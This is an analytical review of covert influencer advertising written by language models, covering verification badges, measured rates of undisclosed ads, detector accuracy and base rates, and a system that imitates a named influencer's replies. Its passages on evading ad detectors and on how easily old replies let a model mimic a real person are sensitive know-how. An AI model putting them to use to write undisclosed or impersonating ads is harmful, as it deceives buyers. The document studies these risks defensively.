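# Covert influencer advertising written by language models, and how far verified accounts limit it

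## Sponsored posts, influencers and verified accounts

An influencer is a person or persona whose social media following is valuable to advertisers. A sponsored post is one that an influencer makes in return for payment or some other benefit from the seller, whether or not the post discloses this. If the influencer hides the payment and makes the post look like ordinary content, it is a covert advertisement. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such posts in any quantity and in the style of a particular person. Some researchers find this less alarming than it sounds, because a post also needs a trusted account and an audience, and platforms have some control over both. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how influencers sell things and what a platform checks before it verifies an account.

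### How influencers earn money

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee per post, which the influencer keeps whether or not followers buy anything. McKinsey's *What is influencer marketing?* puts the fee at three to five figures, even for people without millions of followers, and at six figures or more for celebrities. Under an affiliate arrangement, the influencer posts a link or discount code and earns a commission whenever a follower uses it to buy. Brand ambassadors sign up for longer, six to twelve months in an example from ĠEMMA, a Maltese public financial-education site, and often also appear on the brand's own channels. Some influencers receive only free products.

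US advertisers spent $13.9 billion on creators in 2021 and $29.5 billion in 2024, with $37 billion projected for 2025, according to the *2025 Creator Economy Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2025) from IAB, the American online advertising trade body. IAB forecasts a further rise of around 18% in 2026, according to Digiday's *Here's what the creator economy is expected to look like in 2026*.

Most of the people earning this money are not celebrities. In *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram*, Zarei, Ibosiola and colleagues (2020) collected about 12,000 accounts that had used advertising hashtags such as #ad. Some 37% of them had fewer than 10,000 followers, and only 17% had more than a million. The small accounts drew comments from a larger fraction of their followers than the large ones did, which helps to explain why brands work with them.

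Sellers pay influencers because followers respond differently to an influencer's recommendation than to an advertisement. Sánchez Villegas, Goanta and Aletras (2023), in *A Multimodal Analysis of Influencer Content on Twitter*, take it as background that followers are more likely to buy after an endorsement that seems authentic than after an open promotion. Their own experiments sort posts into commercial and non-commercial, and do not measure sales. Survey evidence is consistent with this view. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Australia*, describes research in which 61% of Australian online shoppers said they often or sometimes come across brands through creators. The share was 85% among people in their thirties and 21% among those aged 60 to 70. In the same collection of surveys, 44% said that a disclosed paid post makes them less likely to act on it. This figure is rough, because people are not especially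 good at predicting what they will buy. Still, a label puts off some buyers, which gives sellers a motive to persuade influencers to leave it out.

Influencers can also easily get away with not disclosing that a post is an advertisement, even though some countries require it. For its *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing research report*, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) showed people posts and asked whether each was an advertisement. 74% chose "definitely an ad" for a brand's own advertisement, compared with 54% for an influencer's. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) explains that a feed has no advertising breaks and that influencers recommend things all the time, paid or not.

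### Three misuses

"AI influencer advertising" covers at least three problems, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about another.

Impersonation is posting as a real, identifiable person without their consent. Viewers think they are hearing from someone they have followed for years, and the impersonator uses the influencer's reputation to sell goods the influencer may never have seen. Tools for imitating named influencers already exist for legitimate purposes. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) describes one built with the influencers' consent and acknowledges that such technology could also produce deceptive posts.

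An invented persona is an account presented as a person who does not exist, so no real person's name or face is taken. Some are openly artificial. Lil Miquela, a permanently 19-year-old "robot influencer" created by a Los Angeles start-up, has about three million followers, and her artificial nature is part of her fame. Other personas depend on viewers not knowing they are artificial. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* identifies half a dozen synthetic influencers, with roughly a million Instagram followers between them, whose operators built up the accounts by posting fake photographs with celebrities.

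Some influencers with genuine accounts and audiences post generated text without disclosing that they were paid. Influencers hid payments long before language models could write captions, but the models reduce the work involved. An influencer who once had time to write up two products a week can now take on twenty, with a plausible story about how they came to own each one.

Impersonation misleads viewers about who is speaking, and a deceptive persona misleads them about whether the speaker exists. A hidden payment misleads them only about why the person is speaking.

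### The reassurance

Bertaglia, Heisig and colleagues (2024), in *InstaSynth*, tested whether synthetic posts could help train software that detects hidden advertising. They had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, write Instagram captions, half of them undisclosed advertisements. The captions looked authentic individually, but stock influencer phrases and a small, poorly connected set of hashtags made them recognizable as synthetic when thousands were examined together.

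In their ethics section, the researchers grant that a language model could write persuasive sponsored posts impersonating influencers and use them to promote harmful and illicit products. They then add that "disseminating such content through official, verified influencer accounts would be challenging", and that this keeps widespread harm down. The remark is brief and nothing in the experiments tests it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. But the thought is a common one and deserves to be set out in full:

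1. A covert advertisement does real harm only if it comes from a credible account.
2. Platforms check who holds credible accounts.
3. Audiences are hard to obtain.
4. Therefore, cheap text adds little harm.

The best defence of the claim about audiences comes from writing about misinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it up, and that generative AI does not lower the cost of distribution. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, add that attention is finite, so a larger supply of false content does not mean that people see more of it. They also argue that demand limits consumption, because a small and very active group consumes most misinformation and already finds as much as it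 wants.

The point about limited attention applies to advertising as much as to politics. The point about demand fits less well, because people come across covert advertisements in content they follow for other reasons.

The claim about audiences also has problems, at least in its simple form. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that on platforms like TikTok, where an algorithm picks what people see, the content matters rather than its creator. ASA's *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows* says viewers struggle to recognise advertising partly because algorithms on TikTok and Instagram regularly show them posts from creators they have never come across. A following is still hard to build, but a post can sometimes reach viewers without one.

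The argument does not apply to a real influencer who hides a payment. That influencer already has an audience and a credible account, which the platform may well have checked. The premises about accounts and audiences can all be true while the covert advertisement reaches everyone the seller hoped to reach. The argument was originally about impersonation, where it is strongest.

### What a verification badge establishes

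A verification badge is a mark that a platform shows beside an account name. Its meaning depends on what the platform checked. Some badges require identity verification, in which the platform checks, usually against documents, that the named person or organisation runs the account. With paid verification, the badge comes with a subscription, and the platform may or may not also check identity.

In *Account Verification on Social Media*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out a threat model for verification, specifying which attacks verification should stop and which should be left to other defences. They based the model on the platforms' own descriptions of their programmes and excluded the badge that Twitter had begun to sell without proof of identity.

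The researchers' model includes two risks. The first is that an account misrepresents the person or organisation that controls it. They compare this to a website posing as someone else's, and the badge to the browser's sign of a secure connection. That sign relies on a certificate, which an authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the web address, much as a platform checks who controls an account. The second risk is a lookalike account, whose name or handle is close enough to a real one for a hurried reader to miss the difference. Fraudsters similarly register web addresses one letter away from a bank's.

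Xiao and colleagues explicitly exclude account compromise from their model. If a thief takes over a verified account, the account keeps its badge, just as a hacked website can keep a valid certificate. The model also doesn't cover whether a particular post is honest. A certificate shows a customer that the connection leads to the shop's own address, but the shop may still be selling fakes. Similarly, a badge can correctly identify who runs an account without helping anyone judge whether that person likes the vitamins.

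Platforms have made the badge's meaning less clear by requiring more than proof of identity. In January 2023 Instagram required an account to be "notable", "unique" and "authentic", and YouTube required 100,000 subscribers. Xiao and colleagues note that people soon came to read the badge as a sign of importance and credible content, although two 2019 studies they cite found that a badge did not make Twitter posts more believable to readers. If those studies are right, an account's credibility with its followers comes mostly from other things, perhaps its history and manner, which no platform checks.

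How many influencers had a badge in the first place? Zarei and colleagues counted them on Instagram in 2019:

| Followers | Share of influencers with a badge |
|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 82% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 22% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 0.5% |

Weighting these shares by the size of each group suggests that roughly one influencer in five had a badge. The figures predate paid badges on Instagram, so the shares may well be higher now. But they count against the premise that platforms check who holds credible accounts, because most accounts that sold products to their followers had no badge. They also weaken the case for badges as a defence against lookalikes. A fan of a film star can reasonably be suspicious of an account without a badge, but a fan of a baker with 8,000 followers learns nothing from a missing badge, since the real baker almost certainly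 has none either.

### Counting the harm

A simple piece of accounting helps to show what cheap text can and cannot change:

**harm = posts published × average views × share of viewers who buy × harm per purchase**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone publishes 1,000 generated posts from obscure accounts, each post gets 50 views, and 0.1% of viewers buy. That makes 50,000 views and 50 purchases. If a single post from a well-known account gets 500,000 views and the same 0.1% buy, that makes 500 purchases, ten times as many, from one text that a person could have written quickly. The strongest reason for reassurance is that a language model most directly affects the number of posts, which matters little when hardly anyone sees them.

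The usual safeguards act on different factors:

| Safeguard | Factor it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's refusal to write the post | Posts published | Text from other models or from people |
| Identity verification as a condition of posting | Posts published, through fewer false accounts | Genuine account holders who hide a payment |
| Verification badge | Share of viewers who buy from an impostor | Influencers who never had a badge; stolen accounts |
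| Limits on how far the feed recommends an account | Average views | Accounts with a loyal following |
| Advertiser verification, an identity check on whoever buys advertisements | Average views, where the seller pays for them | Views that cost the seller nothing |
| Disclosure label | Share of viewers who buy | Posts whose author omits the label |
| Refunds and blocked payments | Harm per purchase | Injury from the product itself |

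The calculation treats the factors as independent, and they probably aren't. If the recommendation feed shows just one of the 1,000 obscure posts to 500,000 people, while the other 999 still get 50 views each, average views per post rise from 50 to about 550. Total purchases also rise from 50 to about 550, slightly more than the famous account managed. The seller needs no following for this, only many attempts and one lucky post, and a language model makes many attempts easy to produce. Whether a feed would treat generated posts this way is an empirical question, and a platform that spots a thousand near-identical posts can suppress them all.

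A large harm per purchase can also outweigh a small number of purchases. If the famous account sells a useless cream and each buyer loses $20, its 500 purchases cost buyers $10,000. If the obscure accounts sell a fraudulent investment and each buyer loses $2,000, their 50 purchases cost buyers $100,000. Kapoor and Narayanan are otherwise sceptical about the dangers of cheap content, but they make an exception for scams that use cloned voices, because these do not need a wide audience to be harmful. The same is true of any illicit product that needs only a handful of buyers to do harm.

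## How much influencer advertising is hidden and how well it can be detected

Judging what generated posts might add to hidden advertising requires knowing how often influencers hid payments before language models could write their captions. This is hard to measure because outsiders can see the post but not the payment.

### An estimate from Twitter

In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021, each mentioning at least one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 carried a disclosure such as #ad. The other 100.7 million were a mix of ordinary posts and unlabelled advertisements. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, so language models are very unlikely to have written many of them.

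To separate the mixture, the researchers needed a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories after training on examples of each. They had no examples of hidden advertisements, because nobody keeps a list of them. They built a training set from substitutes instead:

1. Disclosed advertisements stood in for hidden ones.
2. For ordinary posts, the researchers listed the 20 commonest phrases in posts without a disclosure (such as "last night" and "customer service") and the 20 commonest in disclosed advertisements (such as "use code" and "limited edition"). A post counted as ordinary if it contained a phrase from the first list and none from the second.
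3. They deleted all these phrases before training, so that the classifier had to learn from the rest of the text.
4. They held back a fifth of the examples to test the result.

On the held-back examples, the classifier recognised 89.2% of the advertisements and 91.8% of the ordinary posts. It then marked 24% of the remaining 97 million posts as advertisements. That figure is too high as it stands, because a classifier that wrongly marks 8.2% of ordinary posts will produce millions of false hits even where there are no advertisements at all. Since the researchers knew both error rates, they could correct for this. If *s* is the true share of advertisements, then

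**0.240 = 0.892 × *s* + 0.082 × (1 − *s*)**

and *s* comes to slightly under 20%. Across all the posts without a disclosure, that makes about 19 million hidden advertisements, against 773,393 disclosed ones. On this estimate, 96% of the advertisements were undisclosed.

The result depends on the assumption that disclosed and hidden advertisements use the same language. Ershov and colleagues argue that this is plausible because brands often dictate the wording, down to the phrases and links an influencer must include. They add that regulators so rarely catch anyone that an influencer who leaves out the label has little reason to write differently. But an influencer who wants to pass for an ordinary fan may try to sound like one, in which case the classifier would miss the most casual advertisements and the 96% figure would be too low. The figure could also be too high, for instance if influencers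 skip the label when a post is obviously an advertisement. The researchers concede that they cannot test the assumption directly.

The ordinary examples could also bias the result. Posts chosen for their chatty phrases may be chattier than the average ordinary post, and the classifier would then mistake slightly commercial but unpaid posts for advertisements. To test this effect, the researchers trained a second classifier with randomly selected posts without a disclosure as its ordinary examples. Some of those posts were hidden advertisements, so the classifier learned to label some advertisements as ordinary. It still estimated the undisclosed share of advertisements at 82%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. A third version, trained on labels from ChatGPT, gave 97%.

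The classifier's error rates may be higher on real posts, which are messier than the examples the researchers selected as typical to measure them. For instance, a post entering a brand's prize draw may sound like an advertisement even though nobody paid for it. If the classifier wrongly marks 20% of ordinary posts instead of 8.2%, the same equation gives about 5.6 million hidden advertisements, or 88% of all advertisements. Most advertisements would still be hidden because disclosed ones are so rare, at fewer than one post in a hundred.

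Stricter rules made little difference between 2014 and 2021, as the average brand's undisclosed share fell only from 98.4% to 94.4%. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told influencers to put disclosures at the start of a post. Only 9 of the 268 brands showed a clear shift afterwards. By then, the FTC had fined one brand and no influencers.

### Instagram and the European sweep

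For *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) collected about a million posts from 2010 to 2022 by 400 influencers, 100 each from Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the US. Half of the influencers had more than 500,000 followers. For each country, the researchers trained a classifier on disclosed advertisements with the disclosures removed. The classifiers marked 12.3% of all posts as undisclosed advertisements. Another 3.5% carried a disclosure, which would make about 78% of the advertisements undisclosed.

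The undisclosed share of advertisements was 93% in the Netherlands, 88% in the US and 85% in Brazil, but only 22% in Germany, where courts had heard many cases about unlabelled influencer posts. Some lower courts there had even said that influencers should label everything they post. Ershov and colleagues cite an earlier study of German influencers that put the undisclosed share at 40% to 60%, so 22% may be too low. Even so, influencers seem to disclose far more when they expect to be sued.

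The 12.3% figure is probably an undercount. Fifteen law and technology students labelled a sample of 1,210 US posts, half of which had no disclosure, and found 224 hidden advertisements. The US classifier caught 151 of them, about two-thirds. The students judged 37% of the posts without a disclosure to be advertisements, but the classifier marked only about 14% of such posts across the whole US collection. Missing a third of the advertisements explains only part of that gap. Either the students were too suspicious or the classifier missed more than a third of the hidden advertisements in the whole collection.

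Hiding the payment did not obviously increase engagement. Disclosed advertisements averaged 56,300 likes and comments, compared with 52,000 for undisclosed ones. A few very large accounts dominate these averages, and likes and comments do not measure sales, so a label may still put off some buyers. But influencers who omit the label to protect their popularity may be wrong that it helps.

In 2023, authorities from 22 EU countries checked the posts of 576 influencers. They found that 97% (558) had published commercial content, but only 20% of those (112) systematically disclosed it. Of all the influencers checked, 38% did not use the disclosure labels that platforms provide, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" setting.

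The labels matter because platforms build other tools on them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, includes a manual review of about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers gave only a hashtag or a discount code and left TikTok's disclosure setting off. Their videos therefore lacked the grey "Paid partnership" label and did not appear in TikTok's public library of commercial content, where researchers or regulators might look for them. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

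### Why the figures differ

The figures of 96%, 12.3% and 20% differ mostly because they refer to different things.

| Source | Sample | Hidden advertisements as a share of all posts | Hidden advertisements as a share of all advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ershov and colleagues | Twitter posts mentioning 268 brands, 2014–2021 | About 19% | 96% (lower bound 82%) |
| Bertaglia and colleagues | Posts by 400 Instagram influencers, 2010–2022 | 12.3% | About 78% |
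| European Commission | 576 influencers, 2023 | Not measured | Not measured |

The remaining gap between 96% and 78% has at least two causes. One is the inclusion of Germany, without which the Instagram figure rises to 87%. The other is that Bertaglia and colleagues trained with randomly selected posts without a disclosure as their ordinary examples, much as Ershov and colleagues did for their lower bound. The 78% is therefore better compared with 82% than with 96%.

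The sweep counts influencers, so it cannot confirm or contradict either study. An influencer who labels nine out of ten advertisements fails, just like one who labels none. The European Commission's *Commission and consumer authorities look into business practices of influencers* (2023) gives the sweep's aim as identifying endorsements that mislead consumers, so the sample may not represent influencers in general.

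All three sources suggest that influencers often don't disclose payments. The exact share is uncertain, and in the two studies of posts it depends on how a classifier labels the text.

### Finding covert advertisements one at a time

Researchers can correct for a classifier's average error when they estimate a total, but that correction doesn't help a moderator decide whether to take down a particular post. In *CHASM* (2026), Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested whether language models can make that decision, using 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese platform full of product recommendations, travel tips and lifestyle posts. The models could see the images and comments as well as the text.

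The researchers define a covert advertisement as "promotional content made to look like common content", meant to influence what people buy without disclosing that it is advertising. The author must intend to promote a product for direct financial gain and must deliberately disguise the post. The gain must be money, so the definition excludes a post by an influencer who receives only a free face cream.

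Five students who regularly used RedNote labelled the posts. One student first decided whether a post concerned a product or service. If it did, three students voted on whether it was a covert advertisement. This procedure matched the researchers' answers on 94% of test questions, up from 78% when one student worked alone. The students labelled 612 posts (12.3%) as covert advertisements, a share that matches the Instagram figure by coincidence. Another 1,127 posts discussed products without apparently advertising them, and these make the test difficult.

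The students did not know who had been paid, so they inferred it from signs such as purchase links, invitations to a private chat, exaggerated praise and a focus on a single brand. A covert advertisement subtle enough to show none of these signs would have entered the dataset as an ordinary post. So CHASM measures how well models find the advertisements that careful readers can find. The hardest cases may be missing from the dataset or mislabelled.

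Three measures describe the results:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are covert advertisements.
- **Recall** is the share of covert advertisements that the model flags.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

The researchers tested 15 models "zero-shot", meaning that each received a short instruction and no examples. They also fine-tuned two small models, giving them further training on labelled CHASM posts and testing them on posts left out of that training. Some of the results:

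| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.836 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.499 | 0.787 | 0.571 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.273 | 0.921 | 0.422 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.756 |

GPT-4o has the best reported zero-shot F1, but the DeepSeek-V3 row contains an error. Its precision of 0.499 and recall of 0.787 give an F1 of 0.611, which would put DeepSeek-V3 ahead of GPT-4o. The precision is probably a misprint for 0.449, which gives the published F1 to within rounding. That value also fits the paper's AUC, which for a yes-or-no classifier is the average of recall and the share of ordinary posts it correctly leaves unflagged. If so, GPT-4o still has the highest F1.

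Gemini 2.5 Pro found more of the advertisements than any other zero-shot model, but nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong. More detailed criteria lowered GPT-4o's recall to 0.672 and its F1 to 0.562. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 0.421 to 0.756, even though the model has only 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Part of that gain probably comes from learning what these particular students counted as advertising, and it may not carry over to another platform.

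Zheng and colleagues also sorted some of the mistakes by cause. In 22 of the 46 by GPT-4o, the model flagged a post without enough evidence, and 6 of those posts had nothing to do with a product. The fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes of this kind. Its most common mistake was missing a clue in the comments, which happened in 12 of its 34 errors. Comments are difficult for moderators because someone can add a shopping link an hour after an innocent-looking post goes up.

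### Why most flags can be wrong

A model's precision depends on how common covert advertisements are among the posts it checks. When they are rare, the model can be much less useful even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

GPT-4o's recall of 0.836 means that it would catch about 512 of CHASM's 612 covert advertisements. With a precision of 0.464, it would flag about 1,103 posts to catch those 512, so about 591 of its flags would be false. Dividing 591 by the 4,380 other posts gives a false-positive rate of about 13.5%. The same calculation for the fine-tuned Qwen model gives about 2.8%.

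If *p* is the share of posts that are covert advertisements, then

**share of flags that are right = recall × *p* ÷ [recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)]**

For every 10,000 posts, this works out as follows:

| | GPT-4o, 12.3% covert | GPT-4o, 1% covert | Fine-tuned Qwen, 12.3% covert | Fine-tuned Qwen, 1% covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert advertisements | 1,230 | 100 | 1,230 | 100 |
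| Correct flags | 1,028 | 84 | 900 | 73 |
| False flags | 1,184 | 1,337 | 248 | 280 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 6% | 78% | 21% |

When hidden advertisements are as common as they are in CHASM, about half of the posts GPT-4o flags are not advertisements. If only 1% of posts were hidden advertisements, the model would catch the same proportion of them, but only about 6% of its flags would be correct. At that rate, a platform that automatically removed every flagged post would mostly remove posts from people sharing things they like.

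The 1% is an assumption, and the real share depends on whose posts the platform checks. It could easily be above 10% among established influencers, and is presumably much lower among all users, since advertisers wouldn't pay most of them. The example also assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same, though it might fall if most of the extra posts are not about products.

Flags can still help decide which posts a person should review. If 1% of posts are covert advertisements, a reviewer picking posts at random would read about 100 to find one. Reading only the posts that GPT-4o flags would reduce that to about 17, and reading only those the fine-tuned model flags would reduce it to about 5. Zheng and colleagues want a human to review any case before the platform penalises a user.

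### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other models in CHASM are also old by late-2026 standards. Results since then appear much better. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several newer models on 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers on a Dutch register. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached an F1 of 0.93 and GPT-5 nano 0.92.

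But about 63% of those posts were advertisements, and this makes a high F1 much easier to achieve. A program that flagged every single post would score 0.77 on this collection. On CHASM it would score 0.22. Most of the advertisements were also ones that the influencers had disclosed, with the disclosures then taken out, so they may be easier to spot than advertisements written to stay hidden. (Gemini did nearly as well on the 127 that really were undisclosed, though GPT-5 nano did noticeably worse.)

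The false-positive rate is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how many of the posts are advertisements. Gemini's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.93 imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, nearly the same as GPT-4o's on CHASM. If 1% of posts were advertisements and Gemini's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, again only about 6% of its flags would be right, so a detector with an F1 of 0.93 can still wrongly flag a great many posts. The two collections differ in language, platform and difficulty, so the similar false-positive rates don't rule out progress in detection.

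Both of these models are small and cheap, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. They would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as flagging a post with no product in it. But no person or model can detect a payment that left no trace in the post. This limit also affected the experts who labelled the Dutch influencers' undisclosed posts for Gui and colleagues. Two of the experts were unsure about roughly 10% of the posts and disagreed on about 7% of the rest. The models' F1 was more than ten points lower on the 95 posts that the experts disagreed on or were unsure about.

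Besides the post itself, a platform can examine the account's history, links that earn a commission, and viewers' reactions. ChildSafeAds, a 2026 competition on commercial content in YouTube videos for children, gives some indication of how much extra information helps. Entrants received passages from videos that the organisers had already identified as sponsored. They could use the transcript, the video's description, the platform's paid-promotion label, the channel's name and the product's web page. One task was to choose the right warnings from a list of eight, which included undisclosed advertising and inadequate disclosure.

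*Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the best of the 22 final entries on this task, which scored 0.653. This score averages the F1 for each warning, so rare warnings count as much as common ones, and it doesn't show performance on undisclosed advertising alone. In the team's trials, fine-tuned models reached 0.69, while the best result from improving a model's instructions without fine-tuning was 0.23. As in CHASM, training on examples helped far more than better instructions. But deciding whether a known advertisement follows the rules remains difficult.

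### From human-written to generated advertisements

Nearly all the evidence concerns posts that people wrote, or that researchers assumed they wrote. It is uncertain whether the same detectors would catch covert advertisements written by a language model, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions.

Detectors mostly recognise advertisements by how they sound and look. *Computational Studies in Influencer Marketing* (2025), a review of research in this area, describes the usual method as listing features that seem to distinguish sponsored posts from others, such as more hashtags. These features reflect the habits of brands and influencers. A language model can write like a chatty fan as easily as it can write a press release, which makes it much less safe to assume that hidden advertisements sound like disclosed ones. If many hidden advertisements were written to sound like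 fans, a classifier like the one in the Twitter study would miss more of them, and the measured share of hidden advertising could fall while the real share rose.

Generated posts may also have distinctive patterns, as the InstaSynth captions did. A detector could learn these patterns, at least until a new model produced different ones.

No published study seems to have trained a detector on covert advertisements by human influencers and tested it on ones written by language models. The closest work is *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* by Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), who studied advertisements that language models insert into a chatbot's answers. They trained detectors on advertisements from one group of models, then tested them on advertisements for the same products written by newer models, in different advertising styles, and with both changes at once.

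Simple detectors did badly when newer models wrote subtle advertisements that appealed to reason. One that relied on which words a sentence contained found 43% of these advertisements, down from 91% in the original test. A small neural network that judged pairs of sentences fell from 94% to 63%. The best detector, which marked the exact words belonging to the advertisement, fell only from 99.8% to 98.9% and raised very few false alarms. Subtle advertisements were harder to find than open ones in all 28 of Heineking and colleagues' comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26.

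The best detector's result is encouraging, but it comes from an easier problem. In these answers, a model had added a named product to a text that someone else had finished, so a detector could look for signs of the insertion. An influencer's whole post can be about the product, and it can look much the same whether or not anyone paid for it. The detectors were also trained on generated advertisements, so the experiment can't show how well a detector trained only on human writing would work. The simpler detectors' results suggest that it might not be accurate.

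### What verification can do about it

These difficulties are unrelated to who runs the account. Of the 400 Instagram influencers that Bertaglia and colleagues studied, 80% had a verification badge, as did 97% of those with more than 500,000 followers. At the time, the badge meant that Instagram had confirmed the account was authentic.

The researchers also compiled a list of about 1,500 brands from Instagram's official paid-partnership labels and looked for every post that tagged one of them. Three-quarters of those posts had no disclosure. About two-thirds of the undisclosed posts came from the larger influencers, nearly all of whom had verification badges. A tag does not prove payment, since people also tag products they bought themselves. But if even a modest fraction of these posts were paid advertisements, authentic, verified accounts were already publishing covert advertising routinely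 without help from a language model.

Identity verification cannot prevent influencers from hiding advertising, because they post under their real identities. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the caption, and whether the product is a lipstick or a prescription medicine.

Knowing who runs an account can help with enforcement once someone has noticed a hidden advertisement. EU law treats influencers who regularly advertise as traders, with a duty to disclose, and an authority can act much more easily against a trader it can identify. In the Commission's sweep, 30% of the influencers gave no company details such as an email address or a registration number. The German figures suggest that the prospect of legal action changes behaviour. However, a verification badge does not help anyone notice hidden advertisements.

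## Language models that write in a named influencer's voice

Unlike an influencer who hides a payment, an impersonator has to copy someone else's voice, and followers who have read hundreds of that person's posts may notice if the tone is wrong. A good imitation could raise the share of viewers who trust the post and buy, though it doesn't bring in viewers by itself. Language models could write generic influencer captions by 2024, but imitating a particular influencer is harder, and researchers have only recently begun to test it.

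### Generic captions

For *InstaSynth*, Bertaglia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four different sets of instructions and collected 1,000 captions from each. The captions were most realistic when the instructions left out all mention of Instagram and had the model mimic a few real examples. The researchers compared the results with samples of 1,000 real captions by US influencers, taken from a collection that Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) built for *Closing the Loop*.

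Even the mimicked captions were shorter than real ones and varied less in length, averaging 36 words (standard deviation 16) compared with 43 (standard deviation 52). Real influencers used about 1.7 times as many hashtags and tagged about twice as many accounts. The model made up plausible brands such as @proteinshakebrand, and only about 3% of its hashtags appeared in the real sample. It also wrote clichés like "sunday brunch goals" but left out "check link bio", which real influencers use very often.

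Another test pooled real and generated captions and found the 100 closest in meaning to each real one. Generated captions made up 10% to 12% of those 100, whichever instructions the model had received. The share would have been about half if the two kinds had been interchangeable.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The experiment also tested an easier task than impersonation. Its examples came from many influencers, so even a perfect caption would have read like the work of a typical influencer rather than one a follower would recognise.

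### How SIBPersona imitates one influencer

*From Memory to Behavior* describes SIBPersona (Situation-Internal state-Behavior Persona), which replies to followers' comments in the manner of a particular influencer. Its developers came from National Taiwan University and CMoney, which runs Taiwan's largest online community of investors. They used the histories of six financial influencers on CMoney's forum, all of whom consented. The histories averaged 1,811 posts and 5,554 pairs of a follower's comment and the influencer's reply.

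The system has four main parts:

1. A profile of 50 to 100 words, based on the influencer's description on the platform.
2. Three collections of short entries, which a language model extracts from the old posts and replies. Memory entries are facts, such as the influencer's view that emotions drive trading decisions. Style entries are habits of expression, such as a fondness for thumbs-up emojis. Reaction entries connect a situation to the influencer's presumed feeling and to what they do about it.
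3. A search step. When a follower posts a new comment, the system finds the three entries in each collection that are closest to it in meaning. For reactions, it compares the comment with the recorded situation.
4. A language model that receives these nine entries, the profile, the influencer's post and the new comment, and writes the reply.

One reaction entry, for example, records that a fan called an influencer diligent and beautiful, and she answered with a joke. When another follower called her beautiful inside and out, the system found this entry and replied, "But I still have social anxiety, haha." People who knew the influencer confirmed that she rarely accepts compliments about her looks directly.

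The system stores each entry with the exchange it came from, which makes mistakes easy to trace. It once answered "Thank you" by asking whether "that matter" had been taken care of, because it had learned from a conversation with one follower. Deleting the entry from that conversation corrects the behaviour. The developers didn't fine-tune the underlying model, so an operator can replace it with a newer one.

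### What the scores show

The developers tested SIBPersona on comments from August and September 2025, using only older exchanges to build the collections. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies. It saw the influencer's real reply and a selection of entries about the influencer, then listed the flaws in the generated reply and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. It did this separately for memory, style and reaction:

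**score = 100 − 5 × total severity of the flaws, with a minimum of 0**

For Influencer A, the average style score across four models rose from 46.18 when the models had only the profile to 59.31 with SIBPersona, and the average reaction score rose from 70.78 to 77.88. The memory score did not improve (96.03 before, 95.61 after). This influencer's replies average eight or nine Chinese characters, so there are few chances to get facts wrong.

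A style score of 59 still implies that GPT-4.1 assigned about eight points of severity per reply, for example one flaw rated 5 and another rated 3.

Comparing SIBPersona with a bare profile also makes its design look more important than it is. In a simpler method, plain retrieval, the model sees the nine old exchanges most similar to the new comment, with no extracted entries. These are the average scores for the other five influencers:

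| | Style, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reaction, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Style, Gemini 3 Flash | Reaction, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 42.03 | 68.48 | 43.33 | 70.64 |
| Plain retrieval | 57.05 | 72.43 | 53.43 | 72.59 |
| SIBPersona | 61.09 | 75.84 | 57.34 | 76.48 |

Plain retrieval achieves 70% to 80% of SIBPersona's gain in style, and between a third and just over half of its gain in reaction. An imitator therefore benefits mostly from having the influencer's old replies, which influencers publish themselves, and less from a sophisticated account of the influencer's psychology.

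### Whether people agreed with the scores

GPT-4.1 did the scoring rather than followers, and its reference material was in SIBPersona's own format, which could favour a system built around the same categories. The developers repeated the scoring with reference entries from older exchanges, and SIBPersona still came first in style and reaction. But those entries had the same format, so the repeat doesn't rule out this bias.

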